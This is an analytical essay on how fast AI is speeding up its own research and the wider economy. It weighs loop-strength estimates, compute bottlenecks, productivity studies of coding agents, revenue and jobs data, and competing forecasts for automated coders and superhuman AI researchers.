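A simple calculation makes the two estimates comparable. Let *S* be the loop's strength as a fraction of what it needs to sustain itself. An extra 1% of progress then leads to a further *S*%, which leads to another *S*²%, and so on. If staff and computing power keep growing as before, the long-run pace rises by a factor of

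1 + *S* + *S*² + … = 1 / (1 − *S*)

| Estimate | Loop strength *S* | Pace compared with no loop |
|---|---|---|
| Naam, lower end | 0.1 | 1.1× |
| Naam, upper end | 0.2 | 1.25× |
| *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 0.6 | 2.5× |
| Loop that sustains itself | 1 | no limit |

If progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. That gives an *S* of 0.44, two to four times Naam's figure. With the same 80% share, *S* is 0.19 if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, the lower end of METR's range, which agrees with Naam's estimate. If the pace has tripled, *S* is 0.62, still below 1. METR's central estimate therefore implies a stronger loop than Naam's does, but it is consistent with his conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

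This comparison assumes that *S* is constant and that progress has settled at its new pace, but both assumptions may be wrong. If AI suddenly becomes more useful, research speeds up at once and then slows as the easier ideas run out, so even a weak loop can produce one very fast year. AI might also help with only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of a developer's compute. If AI reduces the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, the total falls by about half, and then progress stalls until someone improves the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such episodes growth spurts. But if the loop is getting stronger, as the paper suggests it may be, an average over the past year understates its present strength.

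The paper distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up AI research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, so AI research could accelerate without a similar acceleration in most office work. That would be enough for a forecast about coding, but a forecast about the whole economy also assumes that the gains spread to other work.

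### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast to double the rate of AI progress. Suppose half of all progress comes from better algorithms and half from more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress requires nine times as much labour (3²).

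Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that research labour had to speed up four to nine times. The figure may now be about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which is surprisingly close. But people often misjudge their own productivity, and counting output is no more reliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day by the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

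Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and several forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. But the same arithmetic supports Naam's point about impressive figures. For progress to reach four times its old pace, algorithms would have to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times as much labour. That is more than five times the labour needed to reach double the old pace, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

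### Compute for experiments

The rule that labour and compute matter equally is only an assumption. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips if clever researchers can learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

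In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether labour can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they fitted one version of their model, labour could readily replace compute, but when they fitted another, the two were needed in nearly fixed proportions. The data can't yet show whether a lack of compute will stop AI from speeding up its own development.

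AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and the compute they use is unavailable for experiments. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Some of the recent acceleration may therefore come from giving agents far more compute, as well as from better models. The share can't keep growing this fast for long, because once agents use more than 1% of research compute, another 100-fold increase is impossible.

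Developers can buy more chips if better AI brings in more money. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add this economic loop to the technological one. In their simulation, fully automating software research, along with 5% of the work in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The result shows how strong the combined loops could become, but it assumes fully automated software research, which is much of what the two sides dispute. The economic loop is also slower than the technological one, because companies have to earn the money and build the data centres.

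Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper reviewed these obstacles in a July note published by METR (2026). They listed shortages of data and of compute for training, running and testing models, as well as the possibility that AI helps with only some kinds of research. They didn't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

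### Research judgment

Good judgment about which experiments to run would ease the shortage of compute by reducing waste. If AI lacks that judgment, people still have to choose the experiments, and their speed limits the speed of research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a "lack of taste" as one reason a shortage of human labour could hold back recursive self-improvement.

The paper's evidence on this is mixed. It cites Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI's ideas for AI research got high ratings compared with people's, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in how AI chooses ideas and carries them out. A high rating doesn't prove that an idea works. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they seldom solve complex debugging problems.

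Differences in how hard results are to check may explain part of this pattern. The paper predicts that AI will help more where checking takes little time and computing power, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes a lot, as in designing a new architecture (the basic structure of a model). A developer can time a faster program in minutes, but may need a large training run to find out whether a new architecture is better.

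Some of the gains that are easy to check are also limited. If a program already gets half of the possible performance out of a chip, optimising it can at most double its speed. For AI to keep improving AI after that, it would have to get better at the choices that are hard to check, and METR's tests of Mythos 5 suggest that models still make such choices poorly.

Much of AI's past progress may have depended on choices that small experiments couldn't settle. The changes that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable, such as the transformer, helped mainly at large scale. An AI that excels at optimisation might improve existing methods very quickly but miss the next such change.

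## What use in workplaces and markets has shown so far

Employers outside the AI companies have now used coding agents long enough for researchers to measure the effects. The gains so far are mostly much smaller than test results would suggest. Some parts of the work may limit the gains however capable AI becomes, or organisations may only need time to adapt. Early gains would be small in either case, but only in the second should obstacles disappear once someone has a strong reason to remove them.

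### Twice as many code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 before the announcement to 44.3 in the study's last month, and the share that developers later undid didn't rise.

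Developers' output doubled in ten months. The researchers attribute roughly a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. Developers produced only about 12% more when they first started using it, and the rest of that gain came as they used it more. The remaining increase reached the whole company at once in early 2026, so the researchers can't tell whether it came from better models, automated code review or something other than AI.

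The gains were also uneven. The quarter of AI users who relied on it most roughly tripled their output over nine months, while light users gained nothing. However, productive developers may simply use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI tools rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

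By the company's own measure, human review was an obstacle it could get around within months. It's harder to say what it lost by doing so. A stable revert rate makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal code that works today but that nobody will understand in three years. Other developers seem to be making the same choice. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that the growing number of pull requests pushes developers to use AI for review. Only 1% of respondents had no experience with it.

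He and colleagues consider the company close to an ideal case, because it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code. By April 2026, the spending they could measure was about $20 per pull request, so cost was hardly an obstacle. Their data end before the current models came out, so the same company might get more from AI now.

### From code to finished software

Merging a pull request adds code to a project but doesn't release a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write code alongside the developer;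 and autonomous agents, which work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The comparison is slightly unfair because only the commit figure includes the effect of autonomous agents. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate the agents' effect on releases because agents can't release software themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases.

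The company that He and colleagues studied counted pull requests, and most of the gain in commits remains at that stage. If its work resembled that of the GitHub developers, a doubling of pull requests could have meant a much smaller increase in finished software.

If this obstacle were weakening, a larger share of the extra code written with newer tools should reach releases. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3 and releases by 1.1, which is 1.7 doublings of code and 0.14 of releases. Interactive agents multiplied lines of code by 8.4 and releases by 1.2, or 3.1 doublings and 0.26. Measured in doublings, releases grew only 8% to 9% as much as code in both cases. Better tools did lead to more releases, but the later stages of the work held back about the same share of the gain.

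In those stages, people still have to review the changes, fit them together with colleagues' work, test the result and decide when it's ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows it, below the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Jones and Tonetti cite for capital and labour. Demirer told Eastwood that companies could use smaller teams, which need less coordination, and move people to the later stages. If that works, this part of the loss is temporary, but nobody has yet measured how much of it companies recover by reorganising.

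Finished programs also need users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found that the number of new apps had grown since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them.

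Another, simpler reason may be that people have only so many hours to spend on apps, so new ones mostly take users from old ones. This would limit the value of extra consumer software even as AI improves, but it wouldn't stop AI from doing all the programming. The marketplace figures also leave out software that companies build for their own use, where faster coding might matter more.

### Hypotheses waiting for a laboratory

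Something similar is happening in science. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). Those who saved time with AI saved almost seven hours a week on average, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). But 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The researchers found these scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be over-represented.

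A backlog of untested ideas can grow without science slowing down. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month, and AI raises the number it generates from 20 to 40. The backlog then grows by 30 a month instead of ten, while the laboratory still gets ten results. It can make more discoveries only if it gets better at choosing which ten to test. Codreanu, interviewed in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), was optimistic that AI would help with this choice. But the survey didn't assess the quality of the waiting ideas, and about half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

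Checking takes up some of the time that AI saves. Among scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking AI's output. Checking can mean reading code or a proof in computer science or mathematics, but in biology it often means running the experiment, so a better model doesn't remove the work.

How long these obstacles last will vary by field. Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields can test ideas on a computer, though they still need computing power and good data. Automating laboratory work in other fields requires robots. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated research systems, told Hall that robots are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Better and cheaper robots could help, but they couldn't make a mouse age faster, so some experiments will take as long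 as they do now. Codreanu expects people to keep checking results in the short and medium term, which leaves open whether they always will.

### Revenue and adoption

Customers are paying far more for AI than they did a year ago. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports that the company took in another $17 billion in the third quarter and that its annualised revenue was $81 billion by the end of October. The annualised figure is the last 28 days of usage fees times 13, plus monthly subscriptions times 12, so one strong month can raise it a lot. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three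 times that of a year earlier.

Revenue growth has slowed since the spring. Anthropic's revenue rose by over 140% from the first quarter to the second, but by 47% from the second to the third. The company warns investors that growth in its annualised revenue will slow, possibly sharply. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue didn't grow in October and November, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its projections. Two flat months are too few to show that demand has reached a ceiling, especially as OpenAI had recently cut its prices.

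The two companies' combined annualised revenue is about $131 billion. That is 0.7% of the $20 trillion a year that Erdil estimated the world pays for remote work, so it would have to double a little over seven times to match it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had about $30 billion between them at the end of 2025, so AI revenue has been doubling roughly every five months. At that pace, it would reach $20 trillion in late 2029, but at one doubling a year it would take until early 2034. Revenue is only a rough guide to automation. Competition can push the price of AI far below a person's wages, so AI may do more work than its revenue suggests, but customers also pay for many uses that replace nobody's labour.

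Most American workplaces still don't use AI. In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports the latest Goldman Sachs figures, which are based on a Census Bureau survey. 25.0% of US establishments use AI, 2.3 percentage points more than firms had predicted six months earlier. The share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Growth in AI use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees.

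These figures count every establishment that uses AI, however little. At the company that He and colleagues studied, light users gained nothing, so many of these establishments may be gaining very little.

Large gains in experiments are hard to find in national statistics, partly because they shrink when averaged over whole jobs and the whole economy. Demirer and colleagues cite a review in which most studies found that AI made people 15% to 50% more productive at particular tasks. If the gain across a whole job were 10%, and it reached everyone in a quarter of workplaces, output per worker in the whole economy would rise by 2.5%. Over three years, that is about 0.8% a year, which is easy to miss among ordinary changes in productivity.

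Economic growth can also come from building AI rather than using it. Investment in AI hardware in the United States is $697 billion above its 2022 level, an increase equal to 2.1% of GDP. Lichtenberg concludes that AI so far looks more like an investment boom than a productivity revolution.

### Jobs

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in a typical month. The count excludes jobs lost because companies stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. In June the bank estimated that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, but HRD America reported that unemployment was still 4.0%.

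Layoff announcements are an unreliable guide to what AI can do. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, found that employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May but only 1,265 in October. AI became more capable over those months, so the fall must have other causes, such as a few large announcements in May or a change in the reasons companies like to give. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI, and those cuts count as AI layoffs even if AI doesn't take over the work.

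Hiring shows clearer signs of an effect. Goldman Sachs finds that industries using more AI tend to have weaker job growth and higher unemployment, with the losses mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers overall. Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*, cites an August Stanford study that put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI about 19% below where it would otherwise be. Layoff counts would miss most of this, because companies don't have to announce that they are hiring fewer beginners.

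The effects may be spreading. In August Goldman Sachs described them as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". By late October the bank said in a memo that they had reached finance, telecommunications and administrative services, according to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026). These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI replaces office workers as soon as it passes tests of week-long tasks. They are much weaker evidence about forecasts for 2030, because we would expect an early decline in junior hiring first if those forecasts were right.

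### Driverless cars and radiology

Two forecasts from 2016 are now old enough to check. Ford promised a fully driverless car for ride-hailing services by 2021, and John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years.

Self-driving cars could handle ordinary traffic fairly early, but unusual situations took much longer. A single driver may seldom meet a badly marked construction site or a police officer directing traffic, but a large fleet meets them every day. A company could also lose its permission to operate after an accident. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year.

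Waymo has since overcome much of this on city streets, where its cars now give over half a million rides a week. By Waymo's own analysis, reported in *Fortune*, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But in November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. Driverless cars have proved possible, but they are arriving later than predicted. Five years after Zimmer's deadline, they still provide only a small fraction of ride-hailing trips.

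In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised more than 700 AI tools for radiology. But *The New York Times* reported that year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

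Several things slowed the automation of radiology. Early tools each looked for only one or a few conditions, and many were less accurate at hospitals whose scans differed from those in their training data. Developers have made progress on both problems. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, discuss results with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for the diagnosis. Demand for scans has also grown, so radiologists can work faster without hospitals needing fewer of them.

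The two cases differ in how much of the job the machine does. A driverless car does nearly everything a taxi driver does, so Waymo can run taxis without drivers. A tool that reads scans leaves the radiologist with plenty of other work, so even a perfect tool wouldn't have made Hinton's prediction come true.

### AI as a drop-in worker

People who trust the trend reply that adoption always lags behind capability, so today's workplace data mostly reflect models that are already out of date. They can point to revenue as a sign that customers are catching up quickly, and they expect the lag to shrink. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that would join a company much as a new employee does. He thought firms wouldn't have to reorganise around these systems, so they might take over many jobs before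 firms had finished adapting to earlier models, and their economic effect could be sudden.

The claim about lag has good support. Developers in the study by He and colleagues kept gaining for months after they got the tools, and American firms have adopted AI faster than they expected. But some failures come from the agents or the tasks rather than from slow adoption. OpenAI's researchers have every reason to use their own agents and get very early access to them, yet the agents still fail or need help on many tasks that would take a person only a few hours.

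Autonomous coding agents are the closest so far to a drop-in worker, since they accept an assignment and return a pull request as a colleague would. In the data from Demirer and colleagues, adding agents raised the gain in commits from 140% to 180%, a smaller increase than either earlier generation of tools brought. Agents also produce changes faster than people can check them, which is one way they increase the need for reorganisation. An agent would fit in like a new employee only if its colleagues could soon stop checking most of its work.

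Driverless cars are a useful test because they fit into an existing system. Passengers order them with an app, as they would any other ride, and cities didn't have to rebuild their streets. Waymo still took six years to go from its first driverless rides for the general public, in Phoenix in 2020, to half a million rides a week. Very little of that time went into reorganising work. Waymo had to make the cars reliable, get permission city by city and build up a fleet. An AI office worker would need no fleet, and a developer could offer it to thousands of companies on the same day. It would still have to be reliable, and in medicine or law it might also need permission. A sudden jump of the kind Aschenbrenner describes is therefore most plausible in remote work where mistakes are easy to find and undo.

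## How forecasters weigh the two cases, and what evidence would separate them

In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project used a model they had built together to forecast when coding would be fully automated. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives their medians as November 2027 for Daniel Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. They disagreed even more about how long it might take if progress is slow. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that it would happen by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. They used the same equations and data, so their forecasts differ because of the numbers each of them put in and how they adjusted the result.

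### From effective compute to a date

The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", which a leading AI company has once it would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At that point, AI alone is at least as productive at coding as people alone, but adding people might still increase output.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from projections of a leading company's computing power and staff. Staff, AI and experiments together improve the algorithms, and better algorithms and more computing power raise effective compute. AI can then do a larger share of coding tasks, which speeds up the research. The automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches a required level. The forecasters run the model many times with different inputs to get a range of dates.

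Nobody has seen an automated coder, so forecasters have to infer from trends they can measure how capable one must be. They use three trends, which they call anchors.

The original anchor was METR's time horizon. Using it requires guessing how long a horizon an automated coder needs, and Kokotajlo wondered whether one month at 80% reliability would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years.

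In August the team added uplift, which is now its favourite. Someone who gets no help from AI has an uplift of 1, so the simplest version extrapolates only the part above 1:

months needed = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders at leading companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He also estimated that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The current uplift is very uncertain, however. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at 4. Starting from 1.2, the formula gives May 2029, and starting from 4, it gives September 2027.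 This large disagreement about current uplift therefore changes the date by only 20 months.

The third anchor is revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. Nobody knows how much revenue a company with an automated coder would have.

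Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which made him somewhat more confident. I would expect some agreement anyway, because he chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project also concedes that its members may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views.

 The three versions also share the same projections of computing power and staff.

### The assumption that moves the date most

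When forecasters anchor on time horizons, the date they predict for an automated coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa points out that changing this one parameter can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

A simplified version in calendar time shows why. The table starts from an 80% horizon of eight hours and assumes that the next doubling takes four months.

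| Each doubling compared with the last | Time to a one-year horizon | Time to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 23 months | 32 months |
| The same | 32 months | 60 months |
| 10% longer | 46 months | 127 months |

The answer ranges from under two years to more than ten, and past horizons are too noisy to rule out any of the rows.

Kwa concluded that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the matter and built a model that doesn't use them. It has eight parameters, where the AI Futures Model has 33. The share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do is

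*f* = σ(*v* × log(*E* / *E*₅₀))

*E* is effective compute, *E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly more effective compute turns into more automation. Kwa deliberately favoured the critics by assuming that growth in capability never becomes faster than exponential by itself, that AI never quite reaches 100% of the tasks, and that the tasks it can't do hold back all the others. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

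The result depends mainly on *v* and on how quickly further improvements to algorithms get harder to find. Kwa puts 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2. Suppose AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026, the middle of his range, and effective compute grows 13-fold a year, his starting rate. AI then reaches 99% around January 2029 if 1/*v* is 1.5, but only in spring 2034 if it is 4.2. (This leaves out both the speed-up from AI's own research and the later slowdown in computing power, which his model includes.)

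Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim is too strong, because he describes his inputs as educated guesses. Critics like Naam doubt that more capable AI systems will take over real work at anything like the rate he assumes. But his model is an answer to one version of the argument from bottleneck tasks, because research output grows at least 300-fold by 2035 in most simulations even though people always keep some of the work.

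The two models also treat the last tasks to be automated differently. In the AI Futures Model, the S-curve for coding tasks levels off at 105%, so AI can eventually do all of them. The model treats a ceiling of exactly 100% as unrealistic, because people would then remain better at some important coding tasks forever. Kwa calls 105% somewhat arbitrary. The curves differ noticeably only near the top, so present data can't show which is right.

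### A year of revisions

The forecasters have changed their dates several times since they published the model.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, around the turn of 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Automated coder, April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder, August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher, November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 |

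The team's forecasts around the turn of 2026 were later than its earlier ones, mostly because it had improved its model. With Lifland's inputs, the model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone, in January 2027, while the new model put it in December 2031. Only about one of the five years came from new estimates of inputs such as the growth of time horizons. Two came from expecting less help from AI before it fully automates coding, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from counting the computing power that experiments need. The old model had also implicitly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. The critics' arguments about diminishing returns therefore account for much of the change. Lifland's own median moved less, from 2030 to 2032, because he had never fully trusted the old model.

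New evidence then moved the forecast dates earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) write in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's revised measurements and several new models persuaded them that horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast, and it rests on his judgement of one model.

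In August the new anchors made little difference. The team also clarified that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI itself had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even the version of the model by Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone substantially slows development. A company would rather have such an AI working alone than the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of an AI this capable before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able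 to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

They used several methods to estimate the new date. Keeping only the simulated futures that match the 1.7-fold speed-up gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027. Staff reports of uplift give mid-2028.

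These results are less independent than they look, because most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. An overall speed-up of only 1.3-fold would not have surprised METR. The February date is especially doubtful. The model gave the observation such a low probability that the model itself may be wrong, and selecting its most extreme futures doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but couldn't reach strong conclusions. Ten days after they published, METR reported that no AI model had passed its tests of research judgement, a skill that a superhuman AI researcher would need.

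### Other readings of the evidence

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research cut his probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains that he had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour time horizons by then, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours.

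Greenblatt expected AI time horizons to double every 170 days, which would have given about 15 hours by November 2026. The newest models reached about 40 hours. He also gave only a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. If the 80% horizon is now eight hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, AI would reach that milestone around March 2028, shortly after the start of the year.

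But Greenblatt had another reason for caution, which the new measurements don't address. After AI could do month-long test tasks, he expected it to take about two more years to automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months to automate the rest of AI research. Adding those gaps to March 2028 gives a date between mid-2030 and autumn 2031, well after the AI Futures Project's 2027. By his reasoning, faster progress on tests has brought full automation closer, but it isn't imminent.

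Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, also thinks the step from clean tests to messy work may take a long time. In July he shortened his timelines by about a year. Full automation of AI research in 2028 seemed plausible to him, but so did a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s. He named four open questions:

- How many different skills does AI need before it can improve itself without people?
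- Do current models lack some essential ability, such as learning from very few examples?
- How far does training on tasks that a program can check improve AI at other work?
- Would a shortage of computing power limit progress even after AI had replaced the researchers?

METR's assessment of Anthropic came out later and bears mostly on the last question.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are overreacting to METR's assessment, because companies had been reporting similar things for months.

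The philosopher Dan Williams is more sceptical. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he accepts that AI will do more of its own research, become more capable and change the economy, but he doubts that this will produce superintelligence and transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that such forecasts predict the largest and fastest change in human history, so they need extraordinary evidence.

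That is a good reason to demand more evidence, but it doesn't identify which step will take longer than expected. Williams himself says none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that sceptics have to accept that the other side may be right. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about the next few years, and both could be right that AI will eventually do most work.

### What the surveys show

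Surveys of experts give much later dates, but the best-known one was done in 2023, before reasoning models and before METR had measured any time horizons. Its medians were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A year earlier, the medians had been 2060 and 2164. The forecasts moved by 13 and 48 years in a single year, so they can't have rested on very firm reasoning.

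The 69-year gap between the two milestones is also hard to explain, and part of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to deployment, but the AI Futures Project describes the second question as asking when all occupations would become fully automatable, which depends on what machines could do. Machines that were better than people at every task should already be able to do almost all occupations. Sarma and colleagues also note that different framings of the same definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

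In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, from spring 2026, the median dates for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success were 2028 or later, but the newest models had probably reached it by November. The panel's dates for AI capability therefore need revising, though this doesn't show that the panel is wrong about the economy.

Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data often reach very different conclusions.

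### Observations that would separate the views

The following table sets out what each side should expect.

| What to watch | If the trend leads to full automation | If extrapolation overshoots | Seen by December 2026 | When it could be known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons on messy tasks | Grow about as fast as on clean tasks | Grow more slowly or stall | Much shorter than on clean tasks; growth rate unknown | Late 2027, if testers repeat the same tasks |
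| Human interventions per delegated task of a given length | Approach zero, as do the hours they take | Level off, or each one takes longer | OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March | 2027–2028, if companies publish the data |
| Progress when compute growth slows | Better algorithms make up most of the loss | Doubling times lengthen roughly in proportion | No slowdown in compute yet | About 2029–2031 |
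| Pace of AI research | Keeps accelerating without a matching rise in chips and staff | Jumps, then settles or slows | About twice the old pace at Anthropic | Late 2027 to 2028 |
| Finished output per worker | Catches up with the growth in code and drafts | Stays far behind | Commits up 180%, releases up 30% on GitHub | 2028, as studies take time |
| Demand for labour in heavily automated jobs | Falls even when output grows | Holds up as people move to the remaining tasks | Weaker junior hiring, few layoffs | 2028–2030 |

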